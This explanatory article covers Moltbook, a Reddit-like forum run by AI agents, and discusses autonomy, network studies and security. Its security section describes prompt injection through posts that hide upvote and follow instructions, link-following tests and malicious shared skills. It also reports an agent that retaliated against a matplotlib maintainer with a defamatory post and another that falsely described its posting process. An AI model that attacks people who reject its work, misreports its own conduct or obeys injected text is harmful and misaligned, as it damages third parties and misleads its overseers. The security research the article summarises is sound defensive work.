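# Should AI agents run their own accounts on social platforms? Moltbook and the debate over bot disclosure

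## How an agent gets an account on Moltbook, and what its founders wanted

Moltbook is an internet forum, laid out like Reddit, where AI agents hold the accounts and humans may only read. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as posting or running code, with no human approving each step. Matt Schlicht, a Californian AI entrepreneur, launched the site in late January 2026, and Meta bought it six weeks later. Its sudden popularity made a question that older bots had already prompted more pressing, which is whether programs should run their own accounts on social platforms and, if so, what people should know about them. One answer is bot disclosure, which means telling people that an account or conversation partner is automated, though how much this helps depends on where the agent posts.

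Because Moltbook is a site for agents, being there labels an account as an agent. Readers assume that a program wrote everything, and the deception to worry about is a human posing as an agent. On a site for people, such as X, an account whose profile marks it as automated can still mislead or annoy, but the people who reply to it have been warned. Unlabelled agents among people raise the hardest problem, because someone may unknowingly confide in a program or count it as one more human opinion. Arguments about Moltbook often switch between these cases, and evidence from one seldom applies to the others.

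### From installation to the first post

Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, open-source agent software that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before the end of January, and Moltbook takes its name from Moltbot. An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and claims its account. The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and talks to it through a messaging app such as Signal or Discord.

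To get an agent onto Moltbook, its owner sends it one message with a link to the site's skill file, a text file of instructions that an agent reads to learn a task. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced parts of the launch version in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. That version opens with commands that save Moltbook's instruction files on the owner's machine. Other commands let the agent register, read, post, comment and create "submolts", the site's name for topic communities.

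The agent then registers itself. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of the site's first 40 days, reports that this takes a single request to Moltbook's server and no credentials. The agent receives an API key, a secret string that lets a program act as a given account, and a claim link, which it passes to its owner. The owner confirms an email address and publishes a post on X to prove ownership.

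Sources disagree on whether a human must claim an agent. At launch, the homepage listed claiming as the last of three steps to join, but *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Most registered agents have never been claimed. However, at least 106,916 of the 108,490 profiles that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected had a linked X handle, which suggests that nearly all agents that post have been claimed.

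After that, the owner doesn't have to do anything. Following the skill file, the agent adds Moltbook to its heartbeat, the timer that wakes it at intervals to check the site and decide whether to act. Each time it wakes, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and possibly commenting or writing a post. A post is autonomous if it comes out of this loop and the agent chose its timing and content without a human asking for it. The owner can also message the agent and dictate a post, which looks the same on the page as an autonomous one.

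In the days after launch, Schlicht said agents woke about every 30 minutes, but the skill file that Willison copied on 30 January set the interval at four hours or more. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and concluded that the interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, after Schlicht gave his figure. He may have meant OpenClaw's own timer, which fires every 30 minutes by default whether or not a Moltbook visit is due. Owners can also override the setting. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers scheduled their own Moltbook agents every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each in a week.

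Because agents fetch the checklist afresh, Moltbook's operators can change what thousands of them do by editing one file. From 8 February the operators also limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell from about 33 to 4. Around 1 March they rewrote the checklist, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow hard limits and explicit checklist steps but ignore general advice. The March figures support that conclusion less well than the February ones. The researchers attribute the fall in posting to the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", which is itself advice, while a new instruction to upvote raised the share of comments with any upvote only from 4.4% to 4.8%. They had four days of data after the rewrite and no comparison group, so fading interest in the site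 may explain part of the drop in posting.

### What "its own identity" amounts to

The agent keeps one username from visit to visit. Its character comes from a text file on the owner's machine. *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Kaitlyn Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that owners typically assign a few simple personality traits. The resulting public profiles are much alike, with 62% of agents describing themselves in terms of AI or technology and 18% as helpers or assistants.

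Each account also has a reputation score called karma, modelled on Reddit's. A high score on Reddit usually means that a user has contributed a lot that others liked, but karma on Moltbook is not a reliable track record. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between karma and activity (r = 0.05), and the agent with the highest score, about 235,000, had written four posts.

Moltbook links an agent to its human owner through the owner's X account. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) cites the site's privacy policy, under which Moltbook receives the account's username, display name, profile picture and email address. A link to an X account is weaker than a link to a person, and about 71% of the linked accounts had a default picture and no biography.

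Moltbook identifies an agent mainly by its API key, which shows only that whoever is posting holds the key. *aCAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to test whether a website visitor is an agent, points out that a human, a simple script and an autonomous agent can all present the same credential. Anyone who obtains an agent's key can therefore post as that agent, and an exposed database made this a practical risk within days of the launch. A later forum, 1F916, relies on the key alone. Its front page, which the writer Howard Rheingold (2026) quoted in August, says it has no login and "no human in the identity loop". Moltbook's claim process is thin, but it at least gives people somewhere to direct a complaint.

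### The puzzle against humans

At launch, Moltbook could not check whether a poster was an agent. A person could copy the commands from the skill file and send them by hand. In February 2026 the operators added a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit machines and block people. Before a new post becomes public, the poster must solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in deliberately garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a human reader. Passing the puzzle proves only that some program handled the request, as Xu and colleagues argue of similar tests. A person can still write the post and have a program solve the puzzle.

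The puzzle entered the skill file on 25 February, but it was probably running earlier, since posts from the preceding week already carried verification statuses. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks on either side of that date. The share of posts with verified status fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, and two thirds of posts were pending. Daily posts rose from about 12,200 to 31,600, and the share that the site flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The researchers judge that the check failed to reduce spam, but their comparison can't establish this. The same update relaxed the rules on following other agents, which could have raised volume by itself. And if pending posts stay hidden, as the design intends, a higher share of spam among submitted posts doesn't necessarily mean that readers saw more of it.

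### What Schlicht wanted and what Meta bought

Schlicht explained on X that he wanted his own agent to do more than answer email. So he and the agent coded a site where bots could spend, in the words Huamani quotes, "SPARE TIME with their own kind. Relaxing." Soon after the launch, he discussed the idea on TBPN, a live technology talk show. TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026) summarises his pitch as a digital "third space", where agents spend time with one another after working for their owners. The phrase echoes the sociologists' "third place", somewhere like a café that is neither home nor work.

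He built it over a weekend by vibe coding, or directing an AI to write the software, and said on X that he "didn't write one line of code". The site sat idle for three hours after he announced it, and then it spread.

The third-space idea depends on agents finding their own topics. Schlicht says they post about their work, so an agent that does physics research posts about physics, and one that handles cryptocurrency drifts towards crypto. He also said that agents helped to get faults fixed quickly by filing structured bug reports. According to TBPN Digest, he had not yet built content moderation or solved the privacy problem that an agent chatting about its work may disclose its owner's affairs.

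The physics example is not typical. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community matching the topic of their own profile. That figure is partly an artefact of profiles too vague to match anything, but agents also copied the examples they were given. Every posting example in the archived instruction files used the community "general", and 63% of all posts went there.

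Reports of the launch credit Schlicht alone, but reports of the sale also name Ben Parr as co-founder. Meta announced the purchase on 10 March 2026 without disclosing a price. *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that both men joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. Meta's stated interest was more commercial than Schlicht's. It praised the founders' method of connecting agents through an always-on directory and expected "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Such a directory would let one person's agent find and do business with another person's agent, or a shop's. That use depends on the register of agents and owners, and hardly at all on the conversation in the submolts.

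A few weeks earlier, on 14 February, Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that Steinberger was joining "to drive the next generation of personal agents", which would interact with each other on people's behalf. Within a month, the creators of both Moltbook and its underlying software had gone to large AI companies that wanted agents to do this.

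### Growth, and the site in autumn 2026

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI’s latest Pandora’s box* that Moltbook opened on Wednesday 28 January. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), a study of the site's first two months, gives the date as 27 January. Later figures come from the site's own counters and from researchers' datasets, including the one that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* and updated in October.

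| Date (2026) | Agents | Posts | Comments | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 registered | 3,130 | 22,046 | Willison |
| 5 February | over 1.6 million registered | | | Huamani |
| February | over 2.8 million registered | over 1.5 million | over 12 million | *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* |
| 29 March | 175,036 seen posting or commenting | 2,364,747 | 14,283,289 | *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* |
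| 6 June | 2,895,874 registered, 206,839 of them verified | | | Moltbook's homepage |
| October (study update) | about 185,000 active | over 4 million | over 19 million | De Marzo, Marin and Garcia |

The registration totals are a nearly worthless measure of Moltbook's size. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told Huamani that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts, and Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners behind the agents in early February. The June count of verified agents, those claimed by a human, is a better measure and is about 7% of registrations.

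Activity peaked early, on 11 February, when Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 33,790 active agents, the highest daily figure in their data. Of the agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had become inactive by the time data collection ended on 9 March. Between the March and October figures, the number of posts grew by at least 1.6 million, but the number of agents grew by only about 10,000. The two studies may count active agents differently, so the 10,000 figure is rough. Still, a settled group of accounts now seems to produce most of the content.

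The site was still running under Meta's ownership in autumn 2026. Meta's more visible work on agents has been on products for individual users. *Meta Plans to Launch 'Hatch' AI Agent Platform in Coming Weeks*, in The Information, described internal plans for a consumer version of OpenClaw. In September the company launched a personal agent named Muse (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse*). It is unclear whether Moltbook's directory plays any part in either product.

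## How much of the activity came from agents acting on their own

A person can be involved in a Moltbook post in three ways. They can write and submit it under an agent's name, tell an agent what to post, or only write the agent's personality file, set its timer and leave it alone. Moltbook doesn't record which of these happened. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* used 61 days of data and still could not tell autonomous, human-directed and human-operated accounts apart.

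The line between directing an agent and merely setting it up is also blurred. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, interviewed 11 owners and had some of them pass questions to their agents. One owner had told his agent to promote a project by "stealth evangelism", pitching it only when another agent asked. The agent picked the threads and wrote the replies. It said of the arrangement, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". The posts were autonomous in that nobody asked for any particular one, but the owner had chosen their purpose.

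### Humans posing as agents, and humans with many agents

Posing as an agent was easy. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, did it to test the site. A security professional later did the same. According to his account, quoted in Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook*, the agents "didn't seem to notice a human among them", and his attempts at conversation met silence or spam.

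People wrote some of the most famous posts. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, found that several viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. MIT Technology Review reached a similar conclusion and called the site "AI theater". Its investigation found that people posing as bots had written many of the most viral posts, including one that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had shared, according to Particle.news' *Moltbook's AI-Only Spectacle Unravels*. These findings make the screenshots weaker evidence of what agents do when left alone. They don't show how common human writing was on the rest of the site, because viral posts are the ones that people had most reason to fake.

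In an often-cited count, Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and concluded that the site "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". But bulk registration inflated that average. Among agents with profiles in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, only eight of the 106,916 linked X accounts had more than one agent.

Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in concluding that there were no bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts. A study by Ning Li of Tsinghua University found that 31% of 22,020 early agents belonged to groups with matching names, such as 167 called "coalition_node" plus a suffix. Counting owners also doesn't show who wrote the posts, because an owner may dictate an agent's posts or leave it alone, whether they have one agent or 88.

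### Reading autonomy from the timing of posts

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the main attempt to measure human involvement. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from the site's first 14 days. The method relies on the agents' heartbeat timer. Li reasons that an agent on a timer should post at steady intervals, while a human who prompts an agent at odd moments will break the rhythm.

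Li uses the coefficient of variation (CoV) to measure how steadily an account posts. The CoV is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. If an agent's posts come 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours apart, the average gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14 hours, so the CoV is about 0.04. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 9, 0.3 and 10.4 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 4.7 hours, so the CoV is about 1.17.

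Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts Li required. Of these, 15.3% had a CoV below 0.5, which Li reads as autonomous, and 54.8% were above 1.0, which Li reads as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

Li then looked for the origins of six themes that had made headlines. For each, Li searched for the earliest post containing certain keywords, checked the timing of the account that wrote it, and compared how common the theme was before and after Moltbook's shutdown in early February.

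| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the skill file |
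| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that the headline-making material was overwhelmingly human-driven. That result is much weaker than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the first accounts. Four accounts drawn at random from the 9,838 would have about a 51% chance of including none below 0.5.

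The keyword search is also imprecise. The first "consciousness" post was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and nothing ties it to the posts that went viral. Li also interprets similar evidence in two ways. Li took the decline in hostility to humans after the shutdown as a sign that people had been promoting it, but attributed the decline in the phrase "my human" to a disruption of the site's automated suggestions.

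The timing of an agent's activity doesn't show whether it acted on its own. One owner claimed on X that his agent had designed a religion, Crustafarianism, and gathered 43 "prophets" while he slept. PC Gamer reported this alongside a sceptic's reply that the model had been "directly instructed to try and create a religion". Both could be true, because the owner could have given the instruction before he went to sleep.

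Li's firmest finding is that four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, wrote 131,399 of the 405,707 comments Li had collected up to 5 February, or about 32%. They posted nearly all of these on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a script working through a list. The 32% may not hold for the whole site, because Zerhoudi and colleagues recorded 2.2 million comments on a single day between 4 and 6 February, more than five times Li's total.

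### Why the timing test fails

Posting at regular intervals shows that an account is running on a schedule, but not necessarily that an agent is making choices. One cluster of posts that Li describes as dominated by autonomous accounts consisted of "CLAW Mint" messages. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 64% of posts in the site's largest community were automated commands for minting tokens, including one called claw. A short script can send those commands on a timer without a language model. *Manufactured Authenticity*, a November 2026 study of online markets, uses Li's measure but treats steady timing only as a sign of automation.

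The test can also misclassify an autonomous agent as a human, since an agent that reacts to events will post irregularly. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running in March and found that 99 had irregular timing, often with less than a minute between actions. They took the bursts and pauses as a sign of automated software, although Li treats irregular timing as evidence of a human. The comparison is imperfect because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments, which Li deliberately left out.

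Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. When Moltbook came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that human-run accounts returned first. But elsewhere Li gives the overall figure as 54.8%. Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after it, and attributes this to heartbeat-driven agents resuming before human operators did, which contradicts the claim that human-run accounts returned first.

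The outage may have produced many of the irregular scores. An account that posted both before and after it has one very long gap in its record, and Li describes removing only gaps under a second. Li calls it a 44-hour shutdown, but the paper's timestamps indicate about 68 hours. If an agent posts exactly every four hours, with ten gaps before the outage and 40 after, a 68-hour gap raises its CoV from zero to about 1.7, and a 44-hour gap raises it to about 1.2. In either case, Li's method would label the agent as human-influenced.

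The heartbeat change of 5 February has a similar effect. An agent that posted every four hours for three days and then every 30 minutes for the next three would score about 1.2. Neither problem explains the low share of regular accounts before the shutdown, so irregular posting was probably common from the start.

If timing reveals human involvement, it should correlate with other signs of it. Li checked for promotional language, signs that a post completed an assigned task, and characteristics of the owner's X account, and found no significant association between any of them and timing. Li takes this to mean that the signals capture separate aspects of human influence, but the same result would be expected if timing didn't measure human influence at all. Li had no posts of known origin to test which explanation is right. Li also acknowledges that errors may remain in the paper, which went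 from data collection to manuscript in under three weeks.

Lai and colleagues tested regularity differently and got a very different result. They took the logarithm of each gap and measured how far an account's values typically fell from their median, a method that a single long outage barely affects. Of 38,199 accounts that had been around for at least 15 days, had posted or commented at least ten times, and had no repeated long silences, 30,076 (79%) passed. This selection and a looser threshold explain part of the difference from Li's 15.3%. Still, because the result depends so much on the method, neither number is a usable estimate of how many agents were autonomous.

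Speed is better evidence of automation than regularity is. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that half of the posts that received comments got their first within 55 seconds. *Autoreflection* (2026) profiles an agent called eudaemon_0, which produced 310 posts and 6,224 comments in 11 days. Some of its comments were over 500 characters long and appeared milliseconds apart. No one types that fast, so people writing by hand can't account for most of Moltbook's comments. How many of those comments followed a human's specific orders remains unknown.

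### What the agents did with one another

The network studies offer better evidence of what agents do together than the screenshots do. They describe accounts regardless of who was running them, so their results apply to Moltbook's actual mixture of autonomous agents, directed agents, scripts and people.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) examined Moltbook's first three and a half days, a period with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. Nearly every post drew comments, but 93.5% of the comments received no reply. The average comment was 1.07 levels below the post, with a direct reply to the post counted as one level. The pattern lasted through the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues covered, when 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

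Reciprocity measures how often an agent that comments on another's work gets a comment back. Li puts it at 1.09%, Zerhoudi and colleagues at 3.3% and Holtz at 19.7%. These estimates differ partly because the methods differ. Holtz studied a smaller group and counted replies to comments as well as to posts. Li's dataset held only 11.6% of the comments written in the period, which lowers the figure because a pair counts as reciprocal only if the data include a comment in each direction. The 3.3% is based on far more data. All three estimates are below the 20% to 70% that these researchers cite for human networks, though some of those comparisons use follower links instead of replies. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, published in August 2026, avoids that problem by comparing comment networks on Moltbook and Reddit, and also finds far more two-way exchange on Reddit.

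Attention was concentrated too. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same share, to 1, when one member has everything. Holtz found a Gini of 0.84 for posts and comments per agent. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) reports a Gini of 0.86 for agents' connections, which is still 0.78 when suspicious accounts are excluded. The paper attributes this to the site's design rather than the agents' limitations.

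The instruction files support this explanation, at least for the shallow threads. Until about 1 March, the checklist that agents followed had no step for checking replies to their own posts, so an agent that followed it exactly would never return to a conversation it had started. However, when the operators made replying the top priority, the share of threads in which the original poster took part did not rise over the next four days. Four days is too short to show whether better instructions would produce real conversations.

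*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether interacting with other agents changes an agent's behaviour in a lasting way, which the paper calls socialization. The researchers converted posts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and tracked them from day to day. The average position of all posts settled quickly and stayed nearly constant, while individual posts remained far apart, so the site had a stable mix of topics but agents did not all come to write the same thing. Individual agents barely responded to feedback or to the agents they interacted with, and none kept a leading position for long. The researchers conclude that large numbers of agents and frequent contact are not enough to produce socialization.

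Lai and colleagues followed the site for much longer, covering 13.5 million posts and comments up to 15 June. They measured how much each agent's posts in a given week differed from one another, on a scale where 0 means identical and two unrelated Reddit posts score about 0.89. Agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. Agents clearly tended to repeat themselves more as they aged, with their score falling by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while Reddit users' scores did not fall. There is only weak evidence that agents also grew more like each other. They did so slightly, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero when the researchers compared agents of different ages in the same week.

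Some agents stayed varied and distinctive. In interviews, the owners of the most distinctive ones said they had given them unusual material, such as theology and slug biology, and one warned that otherwise you get "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents". This is only an association, and differences between the agents' language models may explain part of it. Owners saw more mutual influence than the embeddings show, and 34 of the 50 who answered said that other agents' reactions considerably influenced their own agents. In communities with a larger share of novel agents, everyone else's posts were slightly more varied, but the study doesn't establish whether the novel agents caused this or whether something else, such as a lively topic that week, affected them all.

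### Imitation and real interaction

Sceptics make two separate arguments. The "AI theater" argument is that humans wrote or ordered the striking posts. The other is that agents wrote them, but only by repeating patterns from their training text, which includes many forum threads and a lot of science fiction about machines becoming conscious. Willison leans towards the second. He told a reporter that "most of it is complete slop", and said that in earlier projects he had seen bots prompt each other to talk like machines from classic science fiction.

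The second argument weakens some of the evidence for the first. Li treats the absurd humour of the Crustafarian founding post as a hallmark of human writing, but a language model can easily produce a mock religion. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others and about 9% contained the phrase "my human", which the skill file had suggested to agents.

The blogger Scott Alexander accepts that agents imitate but doubts that this settles the matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, he places the site on the line between AIs imitating a social network and AIs having one. His follow-up, *Moltbook: After The First Weekend*, sets aside the question of consciousness and proposes judging posts by their causes and effects. For example, one can ask whether an agent that complains that its human makes it work on a cryptocurrency site really has that job, or whether anything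 happens after agents discuss a plan as a result of that discussion.

Asking whether agents' posts have real causes and effects is more useful than asking whether agents mean what they write, and Moltbook's record on this is mixed. The agent eudaemon_0 was building a security tool for agents for its owner, so its posts, which were mostly about trust between agents, had a real cause. Another agent told Lai and colleagues that it could not post replies without its owner's approval, but the owner said that no such step existed and that the agent posted automatically every three hours. The studies find little sign that agents change each other, but some of their posts do affect people. One owner, whose agent posted about markets and history, said he valued it for angles he had not considered, which he used in his investment decisions.

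## Security failures and the reactions of prominent observers

During Moltbook's first few days, anyone could read and change its database. Its operators fixed this within hours of learning about it. A more lasting problem is that agents with access to their owners' files, email and accounts read posts by strangers and can take those posts as instructions.

### The open database

Moltbook kept its data in Supabase, a hosted database service. A site that uses Supabase normally sends a public database key to every visitor's browser. This is safe if the site has also turned on row-level security, rules that control which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook, whose founder had an AI write the code, had not turned it on. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that its researchers found the key within minutes and could then use the whole database without logging in.

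The database held 1.5 million agent API keys, each enough to impersonate an agent, along with 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents. Most of the email addresses apparently came from a sign-up list for a planned developer product, so the leak also affected people who may never have run an agent. Some agents had shared OpenAI keys in private messages, which put OpenAI accounts at risk too.

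Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the missing rules 18 minutes later. Moltbook closed off the agent keys and owner details at 23:29 and the private messages at 00:13 on 1 February. Wiz then found it could still change posts and edited a live one to prove it. Moltbook blocked editing at 00:44 and closed the last exposed tables, including the sign-up list, at 01:00.

Security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly independently found the same fault that weekend. 404 Media broke the story on 31 January, and Gizmodo credited O'Reilly with discovering the exposed keys. The shutdown and key reset followed in early February because anyone might have copied the old keys.

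The ability to edit posts was arguably worse than the leak, because agents read those posts and may act on them. It also makes the site's early statistics less reliable. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) recorded 65,306 upvotes for a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity, in a dataset with only 8,827 posting agents. Mass-registered accounts or direct edits to the database could have produced that score.

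### How a post can act as an instruction

A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by placing instructions in text that an agent will read. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that the risk is greater on a network of agents, where bots read each other's output and a single injected instruction could spread.

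The possible damage depends on what the agent can do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* explains that OpenClaw has all three properties. It also cites a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks about a fourth property, lasting memory. An agent may store fragments of text that look harmless separately and act on them later, when they add up to an instruction.

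Riegler and Gautam, of the Simula research institute in Oslo, found injection attempts in 506 of 19,802 posts (2.6%) from 28 to 31 January 2026. One account wrote 60 of those posts, nearly all copies of one another, with hidden requests for agents to upvote a post and follow an account. The abstract of their *Risk Assessment Report* calls such techniques "both effective and scalable", but the researchers counted attempts and did not measure whether any agent obeyed. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler adds that humans had instructed the most manipulative accounts to behave as they did.

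*Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a later study, found injection attempts in about 10% of 137,014 items. Attempts may have become more common since the earlier count, or the later study may have counted more kinds of text as injection.

There is better evidence that agents act on strangers' posts. The Decoder reports that within a week, more than 1,000 agent installations followed links that researchers at the security company Zenity Labs had posted on Moltbook. The researchers only had the agents visit a harmless page, so the test doesn't show how many would have revealed a password.

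### Unvetted skills

A skill can contain scripts as well as text, so installing one may mean running a stranger's code. OpenClaw users share skills on a site called ClawHub. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenSourceMalware had found 14 fake skills, uploaded there within days, that posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected computers. One reached ClawHub's front page. O'Reilly had already demonstrated an attack through a shared skill, as 404 Media described. Cisco's AI security team and Jason Meller of the password company 1Password criticised OpenClaw for not isolating skills properly from the rest of the computer.

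Moltbook gave ClawHub a lot of exposure. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from posts and comments and found that 48.4% led to ClawHub. They attribute this to automated comment spam. The figure doesn't measure how many of the linked skills were malicious.

Moltbook is a skill whose instructions agents regularly fetch from the site. Willison pointed out on 30 January that anyone who took over the site could use those instructions to command the agents. Two days later, Wiz was able to edit live posts but did not report being able to change the instruction files.

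### Whether agents or operators contained the risk

Agents might reduce the danger by warning one another about bad instructions. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, looked for such warnings in 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They labelled 18.4% of the posts "action-inducing" because they contained at least one term from a list that includes "run", "use", "should" and "how to". Replies to these posts contained cautionary terms, such as "unsafe" or "risky", more often than replies to other posts.

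The sentence "agents should be kind" is enough for a post to count as action-inducing, so the 18.4% does not measure danger. The replies are also hard to interpret. If one agent advises others not to run unknown skills and a second agrees that they are unsafe, the method records the exchange as a risky instruction followed by a rebuke.

Zerhoudi and colleagues had far more data and found no evidence that agents enforce norms. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because agents can warn each other without downvoting. Neither study shows that a warning ever stopped an agent from following a harmful instruction.

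Besides the caps for new agents and the posting puzzle, Moltbook's operators introduced a comment limit and banned cryptocurrency promotion in the largest community. These measures mainly address spam, and the ban worked only briefly. Daily cryptocurrency posts in that community fell by 83% after 14 February, but their share of its posts rose from 15.1% to 53.1% after 25 February. None of the measures prevents an agent from treating a post as an instruction. Having agents visit every half hour instead of every four hours probably increased this danger, because they read more text from strangers. Agents also published API keys and login tokens in their own posts, which no database repair can prevent.

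A full solution would have to come from the agent software or the language model. Willison wrote in January that the latest models were better at refusing malicious instructions but "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". He considered CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, the most promising approach but had not yet seen a convincing implementation.

### MJ Rathbun and Scott Shambaugh

An agent can also harm someone who has never used Moltbook. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code. As Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he closed the proposal because matplotlib requires a human who can show they understand each contribution. He had also set that task aside for beginners to learn from.

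The agent then researched Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, partly based on invented details. It later apologised but left the post online. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It later withdrew the article.

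The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person running the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and described giving the agent only brief replies such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also released the agent's personality file, which called it a "scientific programming God" and included the line "Don't stand down", but contained no instruction to attack anyone.

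Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it. One of his main pieces of evidence is that the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. A person is very unlikely to have carried out every step, but the same activity would be consistent with a single order to retaliate. The operator's account is also impossible to verify. Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted alone matters little to the target, because personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace either way.

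MJ Rathbun openly identified itself as an AI agent on a site for people, and Shambaugh knew from the start that he was dealing with one. This helped him judge the threat, since he could tell that the post attacking him did not come from an obsessive human who might want to hurt him. But he still did not know whom to hold responsible. He had to appeal publicly for the operator to come forward, and the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

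### What prominent observers were judging

Some of the best-known warnings about Moltbook were originally about OpenClaw. The headline of Roytburg's *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (2026) includes the phrase "disaster waiting to happen", which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, had written about OpenClaw. A day later, Fortune applied Willison's prediction of a "Challenger disaster" to Moltbook, though Willison had also been writing about OpenClaw. The phrase refers to the space shuttle that exploded in 1986 after officials ignored safety warnings.

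| Observer | Date (2026) | Remark | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | By 30 January | "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently | The site |
| Simon Willison | 30 January | "the most interesting place on the internet right now" | The site |
| Simon Willison | 30 January | "most likely to result in a Challenger disaster" | OpenClaw |
| Elon Musk | By 31 January | "very early stages of the singularity" | AI progress in general |
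| Gary Marcus | By 2 February | "basically a weaponized aerosol" | OpenClaw |
| Andrej Karpathy | By 2 February | "it's a dumpster fire" | The site and the software |
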